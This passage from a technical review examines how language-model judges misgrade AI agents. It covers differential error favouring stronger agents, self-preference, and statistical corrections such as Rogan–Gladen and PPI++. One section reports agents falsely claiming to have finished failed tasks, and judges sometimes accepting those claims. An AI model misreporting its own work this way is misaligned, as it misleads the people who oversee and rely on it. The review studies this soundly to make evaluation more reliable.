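In 11 of the 60 comparisons, a developer would have reached a different conclusion from the judge than from the tests. Three times the judge missed an improvement. In the other eight, the judge's interval indicated an upgrade that the tests could not establish. One case was a change to Claude Sonnet 4.5's agent program and settings:

| Grader | Change in success rate (points) | 95% interval |
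|---|---|---|
| Project tests | −0.4 | −5.2 to +4.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | +8.0 | +2.0 to +14.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +9.6 | +3.2 to +16.0 |

Some of the eight upgrades may be real, since the tests' best estimate was positive for six of them. Simulated judges without agent-specific error disagreed with the tests about a third of the time, more often than the real judges did, so the total of 11 disagreements is not evidence of differential error either. However, the simulated judges would disagree mainly by missing real improvements, because they shrink every gap between agents, while the real judges were more likely to be overconfident about an upgrade.

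Despite these errors, the judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.71 to 0.79 with the tests' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. An error that favours stronger agents moves them towards their correct place at the top, so a judge can rank agents well overall and still be unreliable at comparing close versions.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found a similar contrast in customer service. It tested a common release procedure in which simulated customers talk to each agent, a judge scores the conversations and the developer releases the agent with the higher average score. Across 25 combinations of model and temperature setting, the main judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the success rates from the benchmark's largely rule-based checks. But when two agents' success rates were less than ten points apart, the procedure chose the worse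 agent in 27 of 87 pairs (31%). For pairs further apart, it did so less than 1% of the time.

The 31% error rate has a wide interval, from about 12% to 50%, and doesn't show that the judge's error rates differed between agents. When agents are this close, random variation in the verdicts would cause some wrong choices even if those rates were the same. Averaging four judges' scores left the number of wrong choices at 27, which suggests that the judges share mistakes. Refusing to choose when the gap in scores was within its sampling noise halved the error rate, to 15% of the remaining pairs.

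Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, likewise reports that small leaderboard differences on SWE-bench, *AgentRewardBench* and a customer-service benchmark often do not establish which agent is better. Replacing the reference labels with a proxy can also change which agent ranks higher.

### Wrong labels can look like a lenient judge

Wrong reference labels could produce the same pattern as differential error. Suppose a benchmark's tests reject 5% of correct patches. These wrongly rejected patches would make up about 1% of recorded failures for an agent that really fixes 20% of issues, but about 15% for an agent that fixes 78%, because the stronger agent produces more correct patches and has fewer real failures. A perfect judge would pass all the wrongly rejected patches, so it would appear more lenient towards the stronger agent.

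Li checked for this by having another model, GPT-5.5, review 489 patches. Li gave it the maintainers' fix and the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. Its verdict differed from the test result for 41 of the 175 failed patches that most judges had passed (23%). These disagreements were no more common for stronger agents. When Li used GPT-5.5's verdicts to adjust the labels, the mean false-success rates fell by only two to four percentage points, and their correlations with the agents' resolve rates stayed between 0.81 and 0.89.

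Wrong labels therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the pattern, especially since some agents' false-success rates were many times higher than others'. But the reviewer is a language model and could make the same mistakes as the judges. Li has prepared a blind review by two people but doesn't yet have any labels from it.

The same problem makes a comparison from Rosset and colleagues hard to interpret. When they re-scored runs by two web agents with the Universal Verifier, they also calculated how often each benchmark's own judge passed runs that the verifier had rejected:

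| Benchmark | Fara-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 60% | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 23% | 49% |
| WebTailBench | 25% | 49% |

These false-success rates appear much higher for the stronger agent, but they were measured against the verdicts of another judge. On the externally labelled runs, that reference judge wrongly rejected 31% of successes and wrongly passed 8% of failures. If those rates held for both agents on Online-Mind2Web, about 5% of the Fara-7B runs and 40% of the GPT-5 runs that the reference judge rejected would really be successes.

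Suppose the benchmark's judge treated both agents identically, passing 88% of successes and 20% of failures. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, its apparent false-success rate would be 0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 23% for Fara-7B and 0.40 × 0.88 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 47% for GPT-5. The gap between these rates is almost exactly the published difference. The verifier's error rates on GPT-5's runs are unknown, so the benchmark's judge may have been more lenient towards GPT-5, but that can't be determined from these figures.

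### The same pattern among web agents

*AgentRewardBench* has expert labels but covers only four agents. Li reanalysed the verdicts of its 14 model-based judges and the rule-based checkers on 1,106 runs. All 15 passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed runs more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, by an average of five percentage points, and passed Llama 3.3's less often, by an average of seven. Claude had the highest success rate of the four agents and Llama the lowest.

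The false-success rate of one GPT-4o judge ranged from 4.7% to 17.9% depending on the agent. The evidence is still much weaker than for the coding agents. Error rates varied significantly by agent for only five of the 14 model-based judges after correction for multiple tests, and four agents are too few to show whether error rates change with agent capability.

The effect on comparisons was also mild. The judges' errors mostly favoured the better agent, so they widened some gaps that would otherwise have shrunk. The judges' conclusions differed from the experts' in 32% of comparisons, whereas simulated judges without agent-specific error would have differed in about 50%. Agent-specific error can therefore make a judge more likely to detect a real difference, as long as the error favours the better agent.

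### A reversed comparison in customer service

In another of Li's datasets, the error favoured the worse agent. The dataset comes from tau-bench, in which agents help simulated airline and shop customers, and a program checks whether the final database is correct. Two agents, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, each attempted 155 tasks four times.

On the shop tasks, Claude succeeded 71% of the time and GPT-4o 62%. Three of the four judges also put Claude ahead but overstated its lead. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with an interval from about 12 to 24, so a developer relying on this judge would have confidently released the worse agent.

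The main cause seems to be that the database check and the judge use different criteria for success. The company policy in these tasks forbids an agent from using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation. GPT-4o broke it much less often, and in fewer than half of its successful shop conversations. The database check doesn't test for this, but the judge was asked whether the agent had followed the policy.

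GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in 32% of them. It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's successes and never cited the rule. Li's counts imply false-failure rates of about 90% for Claude and 68% for GPT-4o. If the judge had passed every conversation in which it cited the rule, Claude's rate would have been about 61%, slightly below GPT-4o's. The rule is therefore enough to explain the difference, assuming the judge had no other reason to reject those conversations.

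Many of these rejections were correct under the policy. They count as errors only when the judge is used as a substitute for the database check. This kind of differential error arises when one agent has a habit that affects the judge's verdict but not the reference label. An update that changes such a habit could therefore cause differential error between two versions of the same agent, which is one reason a correction based on the old version's error rates may not suit the new one.

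Combining the judges helped on the shop tasks because their errors favoured different agents. When Li required at least three of the four judges to pass a conversation, the gap was within half a point of the one found by the database check. On the coding tasks, the judges' errors favoured the same agents, and a majority vote still had detectable differential error in 11 of the 20 version pairs.

### Why stronger agents' failures pass more often

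Stronger agents may fail in ways that are harder to spot. A weak coding agent may edit the wrong function, while a strong one may fix the main problem and miss an unusual case that the tests cover. Li did not measure how close each failed patch came to a working fix, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The most obvious failures, empty patches that the judges always rejected, don't explain the pattern, since leaving them out only lowers the average within-task correlation from 0.82 to 0.78.

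Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older version passed the project's tests at almost the same rate, but two judges rated Sonnet 4.5 clearly better. The judges may have favored its patches for looking more professional even though they worked no better, or its patches may have been better in ways the tests don't check.

Differences between tasks also contribute, but in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the judges passed more failed patches on issues that few other agents had solved. Strong agents' failures are concentrated on those issues, which may be why the correlations in the table are higher when the comparison isn't restricted to the same task. On *AgentRewardBench*, the judges passed more failures on tasks that other agents had solved, which raises the false-success rates of weaker agents. Li had predicted the same pattern on SWE-bench, but the results were the opposite,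 so a general rule about which tasks produce convincing failures seems unlikely.

These comparisons can't show that making an agent more capable causes a judge to pass more of its failures. The submissions differ in model, release date and computing budget as well as capability, and several of these usually change together. The SWE-bench judges also worked from the patch alone. A judge that could run the code might catch more of the strong agents' mistakes, which could weaken or remove the pattern. Researchers could test the main explanation directly by planting flaws of different sizes in otherwise similar patches and measuring how often judges notice them.

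### Favouring one's own model family

A judge might also favour agents built on its own model or a related one. Wang and colleagues tested this on their mobile runs, where two of the judge models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, were also used in agents.

Across the six judging methods, GPT-5-mini passed 23.3% of its own agent's failed runs and 8.7% of the other agents' failed runs, a gap of 14.6 points. This could reflect strong favouritism, or this agent's failures might be harder for any judge to recognise. To account for the second possibility, Wang and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the average gap for the other four judge models, about 12.5 points, which leaves about 2 points.

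| Judge model | Own agent's failures passed | Other agents' failures passed | Gap (points) | Gap beyond other judges' (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.3% | 8.7% | +14.6 | +2.1 (−3.4 to +7.8) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.4% | 31.7% | −18.3 | −8.8 (−11.6 to −5.8) |

The judges were not systematically lenient toward their own agents. GPT-5-mini showed no clear preference, and Qwen was harder on its own agent than the other judges were. With the simple baseline method alone, however, GPT-5-mini's extra gap was 11 points (interval 0.8 to 21), which suggests leniency. This result could be chance, since it rests on only 56 failed runs and is one of several comparisons, but the baseline method is also the most accurate way to use that judge.

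The 12.5-point gap among the other judges also suggests that error rates depend on the agent. The GPT-5-mini agent produced only 56 of the benchmark's 439 failures, so it was probably the strongest of the four agents. If so, the judges passed its failures more often for the same reason they pass those of strong coding agents, whatever that reason is. A simpler test would have made this look like self-preference.

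Bodhwani and colleagues found signs of self-preference in customer service. On a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents 0.75 points higher, relative to other agents, than GPT-5.5 did. With only two judges, the comparison can't show whether Claude Opus 4.8 overrated Claude agents or GPT-5.5 underrated them. Unlike Wang and colleagues' analysis, it also doesn't separate successful runs from failed ones. Bodhwani and colleagues found that the difference did not disrupt the overall ranking, so a real preference of that size would matter most to a developer who releases any agent above a fixed score.

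Li's results are mixed too. Of 14 same-family comparisons on *AgentRewardBench*, three were nominally significant. A Claude judge passed more of Claude's failures and a Qwen judge passed more of Qwen's successes, but the Llama judge passed fewer of Llama's failures. If judges favour their own family, the effect isn't consistent enough to explain why every judge is more lenient towards stronger agents.

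### The agent's own report of success

Many judges also read what the agent wrote about its own work, and Lù and colleagues found that judges sometimes accept false claims there. If some agents make false claims more often than others, a judge that accepts them will have different error rates for different agents.

Agents differ greatly in how often they claim to have finished a task they failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed customer-service conversations by eight models. The paper uses "false success" for these claims, not for a judge's mistake. Agents built on GPT-5.2 made such claims in 13% of their failures, and those built on Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%.

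Advani gave about 300 conversations to judges. Three of the judges rated failures as more likely to be successes, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent ended by claiming completion than when it admitted a problem. This doesn't necessarily mean that the claims fooled the judges, because an admission of failure is good evidence that a run failed. An agent that reports its failures honestly is easier to grade, and for that reason alone judges will have a lower false-success rate on it.

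Removing the closing message is a better test of its influence. Removing it made four of the five judges slightly better at telling false claims from real successes, but the best AUROC was still only 0.64. This part of the test had about 200 conversations, so the improvements could be due to chance. The judges would have struggled with these conversations anyway.

Li ran a randomised experiment on 21 of the coding agents and 100 issues to test whether an agent's final message affects the judges' grades. The judges graded each patch three times, in random order: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The mismatched message shows whether adding any message has an effect, regardless of its content.

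| Judge | Change in false-success rate with the agent's own message (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | −1.8 to +3.5 |

Neither the agent's own message nor the unrelated one had a detectable effect. The intervals rule out an average increase of more than about 3.5 points, far less than the gap of 21 to 26 points between stronger and weaker agents. The agent's message couldn't have caused that gap in any case, because the judges in the main study never saw it.

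This result is consistent with the examples from web tasks. A coding judge gets the whole patch, so a closing message adds little. The web judge that accepted the wrong product page had no screenshot to compare with the agent's description. An agent's report may therefore matter mainly when the judge can't check it, but testing that would require repeating Li's experiment on web runs with and without screenshots.

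## Correcting judged success rates for known errors

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can remove the bias they cause. Solving the formula for the judged success rate for the true rate gives:

true rate = (judged rate − FPR) / J

For the weak agent in the running example, the corrected rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.10, and for the stronger one it is (0.45 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.50. Both match the true rates. Subtracting the false-success rate removes the passes that an agent would get even if it failed every run, and dividing by J undoes the shrinkage.

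Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and flag some healthy people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval.

### Two sources of uncertainty

The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The agent made only a limited number of runs, and the developer estimated the judge's error rates from a limited calibration sample. With n judged runs, m₀ labelled failures and m₁ labelled successes, the variance is approximately:

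[judged rate × (1 − judged rate) / n + (1 − true rate)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ + (true rate)² × recall × (1 − recall) / m₁] / J²

Suppose the developer has 1,000 judged runs of the weak agent and labels another 200, of which 20 succeeded and 180 failed. The three terms in the brackets are 0.00014, 0.00041 and 0.00008. Dividing their sum by 0.49 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, or an interval of about seven points either side of 10%. More than three quarters of the variance comes from the 200 labeled runs, so judging more runs would barely help.

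The published interval is adjusted for small samples. The calculation adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each labelled group, and about two imaginary passes and two imaginary rejections to the judged runs. It also moves the centre slightly and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. For the weak agent, the interval runs from about 3% to 18%. In simulations with 1,000 judged runs and 200 labelled ones, intervals of this kind contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw judged rate almost never contained it, except when the true rate was near the value at which the judge's errors cancel.

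A judge with a low J makes the correction much less precise. If recall were 30% instead of 80%, J would be 0.20, and the same number of labels would give an interval of about ±24 points.

The weak agent's 20 labelled successes are too few to estimate the judge's recall precisely. This has little effect on the weak agent's corrected rate, because the formula multiplies the uncertainty in recall by the square of a 10% success rate. But if the developer reuses the same labels to correct the stronger agent's rate, the interval widens to almost 14 points either side. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, it would be about eight points either side.

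The correction can also give impossible success rates, negative when the judged rate is below the false-success rate and over 100% when it is above recall. For example, the Universal Verifier's 71% pass rate for GPT-5 on WebVoyager, corrected with the error rates from its internal test set, becomes (0.71 − 0.01) / 0.67 = 104%. Capping this at 100% would hide evidence that the error rates may not apply to these runs.

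Even when the error rates are right on average, correction can make the estimate less accurate. At a base rate of one third, the two kinds of error made by the judge in the running example cancel, so its raw success rate is unbiased, with an interval of about ±3 points for 1,000 runs. Correcting it with 200 labels would widen the interval to about ±8 points. Fiedler cites a similar 2003 warning from veterinary epidemiology. But the developer usually doesn't know in advance that the errors cancel, and at most other base rates the raw rate's narrow interval would be misleading.

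### When labels alone are better

A developer with 200 labelled runs could also ignore the judge and report the share of those runs that succeeded. For the weak agent, this gives 10%, plus or minus about four points, which is a narrower interval than the corrected judge's plus or minus seven.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows when the corrected judge would do better, assuming unlimited judged runs. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, J must be at least 0.71 even at the most favourable base rate, 50%. At a base rate of 10%, the judge must grade about 93% of each class correctly.

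The paper also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier set of comparisons. Because these judges compared chatbot answers, the results don't show how many agent judges would meet the condition, but several of the judges described earlier have a J well below 0.71.

The Rogan–Gladen correction compares poorly because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not also to estimate directly how often the agent succeeds.

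### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate the two error rates separately. It measures how far the judge's success rate differs from the human one on the labelled runs, then adjusts the judged rate by that difference:

PPI estimate = judged rate on the other runs + (human rate − judged rate on the labelled runs)

On the 200 labelled runs, people find 20 successes (10%) and the judge passes 34 (17%). The judge's rate is seven percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 17% − 7 points = 10%.

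A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and lets the developer choose how much weight to give the judge:

PPI++ estimate = human rate + λ × (judged rate on the other runs − judged rate on the labelled runs)

With λ = 0, the judge has no influence on the estimate, and with λ = 1, the result is ordinary PPI. For the weak agent, a λ of about 0.37 minimises the variance. Suppose people pass 12% of the labelled sample, while the judge passes 20% of it but only 17% of the other runs. The judge's lower pass rate on the other runs suggests that the labelled sample contains more successes than usual by chance, so PPI++ lowers the estimate from 12% to 12% − 0.37 × (20% − 17%) = 10.9%.

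The table gives approximate 95% intervals for both agents, with 200 labelled runs and 1,000 others.

| Method | Weak agent (true rate 10%) | Stronger agent (true rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judged rate | 17% ± 2.3 | 45% ± 3.1 |
| Human labels only | 10% ± 4.2 | 50% ± 6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% ± 7.0 | 50% ± 8.3 |
| PPI | 10% ± 5.1 | 50% ± 6.1 |
| PPI++ | 10% ± 3.6 | 50% ± 5.3 |

The raw rate has the narrowest interval, but it is the only biased estimate. PPI++ is the most precise of the others for both agents. Ordinary PPI is less precise than the labels alone for the weak agent, because it always gives the judge full weight.

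*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this order holds generally in large samples. PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible from a set of pass-or-fail verdicts and randomly chosen labels. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI's. For a judge that was right on 60% of each class, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

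The advantage over labels alone can still be small. The paper also compared the methods on 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena comparisons per pair of models, with people's choices known for a tenth of them. The 90% intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the possible range, and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. The 40 to 50 human labels alone would give an interval no wider than about 0.26. The judges in that test had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, so their verdicts probably added little information.

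Another method, maximum likelihood, finds the base rate, recall and false-success rate that make all the verdicts and labels most probable. In large samples it is as precise as PPI++. A constrained version limits the error rates to a plausible range, such as one taken from earlier audits. This prevents absurd estimates when there are few labels, but the estimates then depend partly on the limits.

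Limits like these are also useful when there are no new labels. Suppose a judge passes 17% of an agent's runs, and the developer is confident only that its false-success rate is between 5% and 15% and its recall between 70% and 90%. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 3% to 18%. That range doesn't include sampling error, and it may be wrong if either rate falls outside its limits.

### When the base rate changes

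PPI++ is the better method when the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs under evaluation. The other method can be better when a developer reuses old labels.

Suppose the developer has labelled only the weak agent's runs, and the judge has the same error rates on both agents. The stronger agent's judged success rate is 45% and its true rate is 50%. Rogan–Gladen correctly estimates 50%. PPI subtracts the seven points by which the judge overstated the weak agent's rate and gets 38%. PPI++ is even further off. It starts from the weak agent's labelled rate of 10% and adds the difference between the two agents' judged rates with a weight of only 0.37, so its estimate is 10% + 0.37 × (45% − 17%) = 20%.

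PPI requires the average difference between judge and human labels to be the same in the calibration sample and the evaluated data. That difference depends on the mix of successes and failures as well as on the judge's error rates. Rogan–Gladen requires only the two error rates to be the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirmed this in a simulation with a true success rate of 50% and calibration samples whose success rates ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen was the only method compared that stayed unbiased across that range.

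Fiedler shows that setting λ to 1/J fixes PPI++ for this case. In the example, that gives 10% + 28% / 0.70 = 50%. But the result is equivalent to the Rogan–Gladen correction and is just as sensitive to a low J, so a developer who reuses another agent's labels loses the precision of PPI++.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, suggest testing whether an existing calibration still works before relying on it. Their method uses labelled examples to estimate the expected outcome at each judge score. For every new system, the developer labels a small sample and checks whether the predictions are right on average. If they aren't, the developer recalibrates with labels from that system or declines to report an absolute score.

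A change in base rate alone can make this check fail. For the weak agent, the chance of success is 47% when the running judge passes an attempt and 2% when it rejects one. Applying those figures to the stronger agent would predict a success rate of about 22%, so even a small labelled sample would reveal the problem.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on five chatbot systems answering 4,961 prompts. The calibration carried over to systems similar to the original one but failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, whose answers scored 0.31 lower on average than predicted. The reference labels came from GPT-5 instead of people, so the test shows that the method can detect a change relative to a stronger model's ratings.

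This kind of check detects large errors much more reliably than small ones. With 50 labelled runs of an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the interval around the average prediction error would extend about seven percentage points either side. The check would usually miss a five-point calibration error, which could easily change a release decision.

### A judge that finds no problems

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automatic check on a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated the test conversations and deliberately included many difficult situations. Human reviewers then read the transcripts and listed the problems.

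In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that the reviewers found, or 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). It flagged nothing in a batch of 100 conversations, where the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Across all batches, it caught about 18% of the recurring problems, which is the source of the "one in five" in the title.

The paper treats a problem as the positive class, the reverse of the convention used here, so a missed problem is a false success and a false alarm is a false failure. Catching one problem in five therefore corresponds to a false-success rate of roughly 80%. The match is only approximate because the 18% is a share of problem types, while a false-success rate is a share of failed runs.

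The misses came mainly from how the pass-or-fail verdict was set, not from the language model. The model scored each conversation on three qualities and could also write a note about a suspected bug, but none of this affected the verdict. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model wrote bug notes on 125, and all 220 passed. The scoring sheet had no category for faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation, so 113 of the 114 notes about them came with a failing score for "brand voice". The study is therefore better evidence about how a company connected a judge to its release check than about how well the model spots failures.

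A problem rate of zero is the same as a judged success rate of 100%. If the check passes everything, its recall and false-success rate are both 100% and J is zero, so the correction becomes:

true rate = (1 − 1) / 0

which has no answer. The check would report 100% for an agent that always succeeded and for one that always failed.

Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that, without human data, finding no problems can never put an upper limit on the true problem rate. If earlier labels had shown that a check catches 20% of failed runs and raises no false alarms, finding no problems in 100 runs would make a true failure rate above about 15% unlikely. But no earlier labels had established a catch rate for this check, and it had caught none of the 23 defects in the same batch.

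When such a check does flag some runs, the corrected rate depends heavily on small errors that are hard to measure. Suppose the check passes 90% of runs and has a false-success rate of 80%. If it passes every real success, the true success rate is (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 50%. If it passes 95% of them, the true rate is (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.15 = 67%. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often the check flagged real successes, so they present their corrected figures as illustrations.

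### Using old error rates for a new agent

A judge's error rates can differ between versions of an agent, as the coding-agent results showed. Developers can avoid repeated labeling by estimating the error rates once, from labeled runs of the current version, and using them to correct every later version, but those corrections may be inaccurate.

Take the earlier example of two versions that both succeed on 10% of runs, where a rise in the judge's false-success rate from 10% to 15% creates a false improvement of 4.5 points. Correcting both judged rates with the old version's error rates gives:

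old version: (0.170 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 10.0%

new version: (0.215 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 16.4%

The correction has increased the false improvement to 6.4 points.

Li derives the general result. Let p be the new version's true success rate, J the judge's true-success rate minus its false-success rate, and δ the part of the judged gap that comes from changes in the judge's error rates (the differential component). The new version's judged rate is then the old false-success rate + old J × p + δ. Subtracting the old false-success rate and dividing by the old J gives p + δ/J. The correction therefore removes the shrinkage but enlarges δ, because J is less than 1. Here δ is 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5 points, which the correction increases to 4.5 / 0.70 = 6.4 points.

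Whether correction is worthwhile depends on the true gap between the versions and on which version δ favours. Without correction, the error in the measured gap is δ minus 0.30 times the true gap. If δ is 4.5 points in favour of the better version, it partly offsets the shrinkage, and correction helps only when the true gap is more than about 36 points. If δ favours the worse version by the same amount, correction helps once the true gap exceeds about six points, though successive versions are often closer than that.

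Li tested the correction on the 20 pairs of coding-agent versions described earlier, using each old version's test results to estimate the judges' error rates. The correction raised the average error in the gap from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points and made the result worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. In 35% of comparisons, it produced a success rate below 0% or above 100%.

The judges' median J was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction made every error several times larger. When Li repeatedly resampled the tasks to measure the uncertainty, 24.6% of the samples gave at least one J of zero or less. The correction has no sensible value for those samples, so Li had to leave them out, and the interval for the ratio of corrected to uncorrected error applies only to the rest.

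The correction would have increased the average error somewhat even without differential error, because it also amplifies chance variation. In 200 simulations with judges that treated every agent alike on a given task and outcome, it increased the average error by a factor of 1.7. The factor in the real data was 5.2, and no simulation came close to that.

Correction does less damage when the judge is better. On the part of the data that Claude Opus 5.5 was able to grade, correction raised the average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. For the web-agent judges, whose J was generally higher than that of the coding judges, it raised the error from 4.3 to 6.7 points and was worse than leaving the scores alone in 58% of comparisons. Reuse did not lower the average error on any of Li's datasets.

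### Checking whether calibration can be shared

Fiedler examined the same problem with two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on an exam-style benchmark called MMLU-Pro. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. For the shared correction, Fiedler estimated the error rates from Qwen's labels and applied them to both models. These are the estimated leads of Gemma over Qwen with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% intervals:

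| Method | Maths (true lead +0.3 points) | Biology (true lead +4.8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judged rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction made a real lead of five points look like a deficit of 33, and its interval was well clear of the true difference. Using separate labels for each model removed this false certainty but left the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right with no more labels in total than the shared correction used.

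However, PPI++ overstated the lead, and its interval also missed the true value. Fiedler treats this as a warning about very poor judges. Chance may be a simpler explanation, because PPI++ is unbiased when the labelled questions are a random sample, and all these results come from one random split of the questions.

Fiedler recommends that developers report J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before using a shared calibration. In biology, the difference would have been a clear warning, since J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In maths, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still wrongly put Qwen ahead. The same happened with a stronger judge, whose J values were 0.64 and 0.67.

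Comparing J can also miss a judge's leniency towards a new agent. If recall and the false-success rate both rise by five points, J stays the same, but the corrected success rate is too high by 0.05 / J, which is seven points for the judge in the running example. Developers should therefore compare the two error rates separately, which requires labelled runs from the new agent. With those labels, they can usually estimate the new agent's success rate directly using PPI++.

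### Paired audits

Li recommends a paired audit, which uses the labels to measure the difference between two versions on the same tasks. The developer runs both versions on every task and gets reference labels for both runs on a random sample of tasks. The difference on each labelled task is 1 if only the new version succeeded, −1 if only the old one did and 0 otherwise. PPI++ then combines these differences with the judge's verdicts on all the tasks.

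Because the labels come from the current outputs of both versions, the judge's differential error makes the judge less useful but doesn't bias the result, even if the judge strongly favours one version.

Using the judge saved very little labelling in Li's tests. In simulated audits of 80 tasks for the coding agents, the 95% interval was 14.9 points wide with labels alone and 14.2 with PPI++, about 5% narrower. Ordinary PPI, which gives the judge full weight, widened the interval to 19.8 points. For the web agents, whose judges were better, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%.

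Part of the reason is that two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks on which their outcomes differ contribute to the gap, while the judge can make mistakes on all of them. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judged differences and the true ones:

effective number of labels = actual number / (1 − ρ²)

For the coding agents, the median ρ was 0.21, so 80 labelled tasks give about as much precision as 84 would without the judge's verdicts. The corresponding correlation for a single version's success rate was 0.31.

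Even a fairly good judge helps less when comparing two versions of an agent than when estimating a single success rate. The judge in the running example has a Matthews correlation of 0.56 on the weak agent, so with plenty of judged runs, each label is worth 1.45 labels used without the judge when estimating that agent's success rate. If the outcomes of two such versions had a correlation of 0.6 and the judge's errors on them were unrelated, the gain under Li's formula would fall from 0.45 to 0.45 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.18. The confidence interval for the difference would then be only about 8% narrower than without the judge. The judge helps more if it tends to make the same mistakes on both versions, because those mistakes cancel in the difference.

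Concentrating the labels on tasks where the judge gave the two versions different verdicts didn't help with the coding agents, and the interval was 15.0 points wide. Averaging three judges' verdicts raised the average value of a label from 1.08 to 1.15 but tripled the judging cost.

Detecting a small gap between two versions of an agent also takes far more labels than most audits provide. In Li's example, the two versions have different outcomes on a quarter of tasks, and their success rates are five percentage points apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap on a benchmark of 300 tasks, a developer would have to label about 217 tasks without a judge, or 202 with a judge as useful as the typical web-agent judge. Showing that the gap would hold on future tasks of the same kind would take 778 labels without the judge or 613 with it. Both numbers are larger than the benchmark, so correcting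 the judge's errors can't make up for the shortage of tasks.

### A procedure for evaluators

1. **Define success before collecting verdicts.** Give the judge and the annotators the same definition. A correction moves the judged rate towards the reference labels, so if the annotators ignore a rule that matters to users, the corrected rate will ignore it too. If a reliable test of the outcome exists and is cheap to run, use it on every run and skip the correction.

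2. **Run every agent on the same tasks and judge all the runs.** Keep the judge's model, prompt and threshold fixed, and decide in advance how to count undecided runs.

3. **Draw the runs to label at random from the current agents' outputs.** Annotators should not see the judge's verdicts. To estimate one agent's success rate to within five points, about 140 labels are enough at a 10% base rate without a judge, or about 95 with the running judge and plenty of judged runs. At a 50% base rate, the figures are about 385 and 195. For a comparison, label both agents' runs on each chosen task. Li suggests at least 40 tasks as a rough minimum, because intervals from smaller audits missed the true gap too often.

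4. **Count the four outcomes separately for each agent.** Calculate recall, the false-success rate and J, with intervals. If J is close to zero, the judge can contribute almost nothing, and the labels alone are the simplest estimate.

5. **Use PPI++ for the main estimate.** For a comparison, apply it to the differences on each task. Choose λ from the data only if the audit is large enough, or set it from a separate pilot sample.

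6. **Treat reused error rates as assumptions.** If labels for a new agent are impossible to get, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction over a range of plausible error rates and report the whole range. In the example of the two equal versions, a false-success rate between 10% and 15% would put the new version's success rate between 10% and 16.4%, a range that includes no improvement at all.

7. **Publish the raw judged rate beside the corrected one.** State whether the interval covers uncertainty in the calibration sample as well as in the judged runs. If the interval for the gap between two versions includes zero, collect more labels or tasks before claiming that either is better.

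## Reinforcement learning with deliberately corrupted rewards

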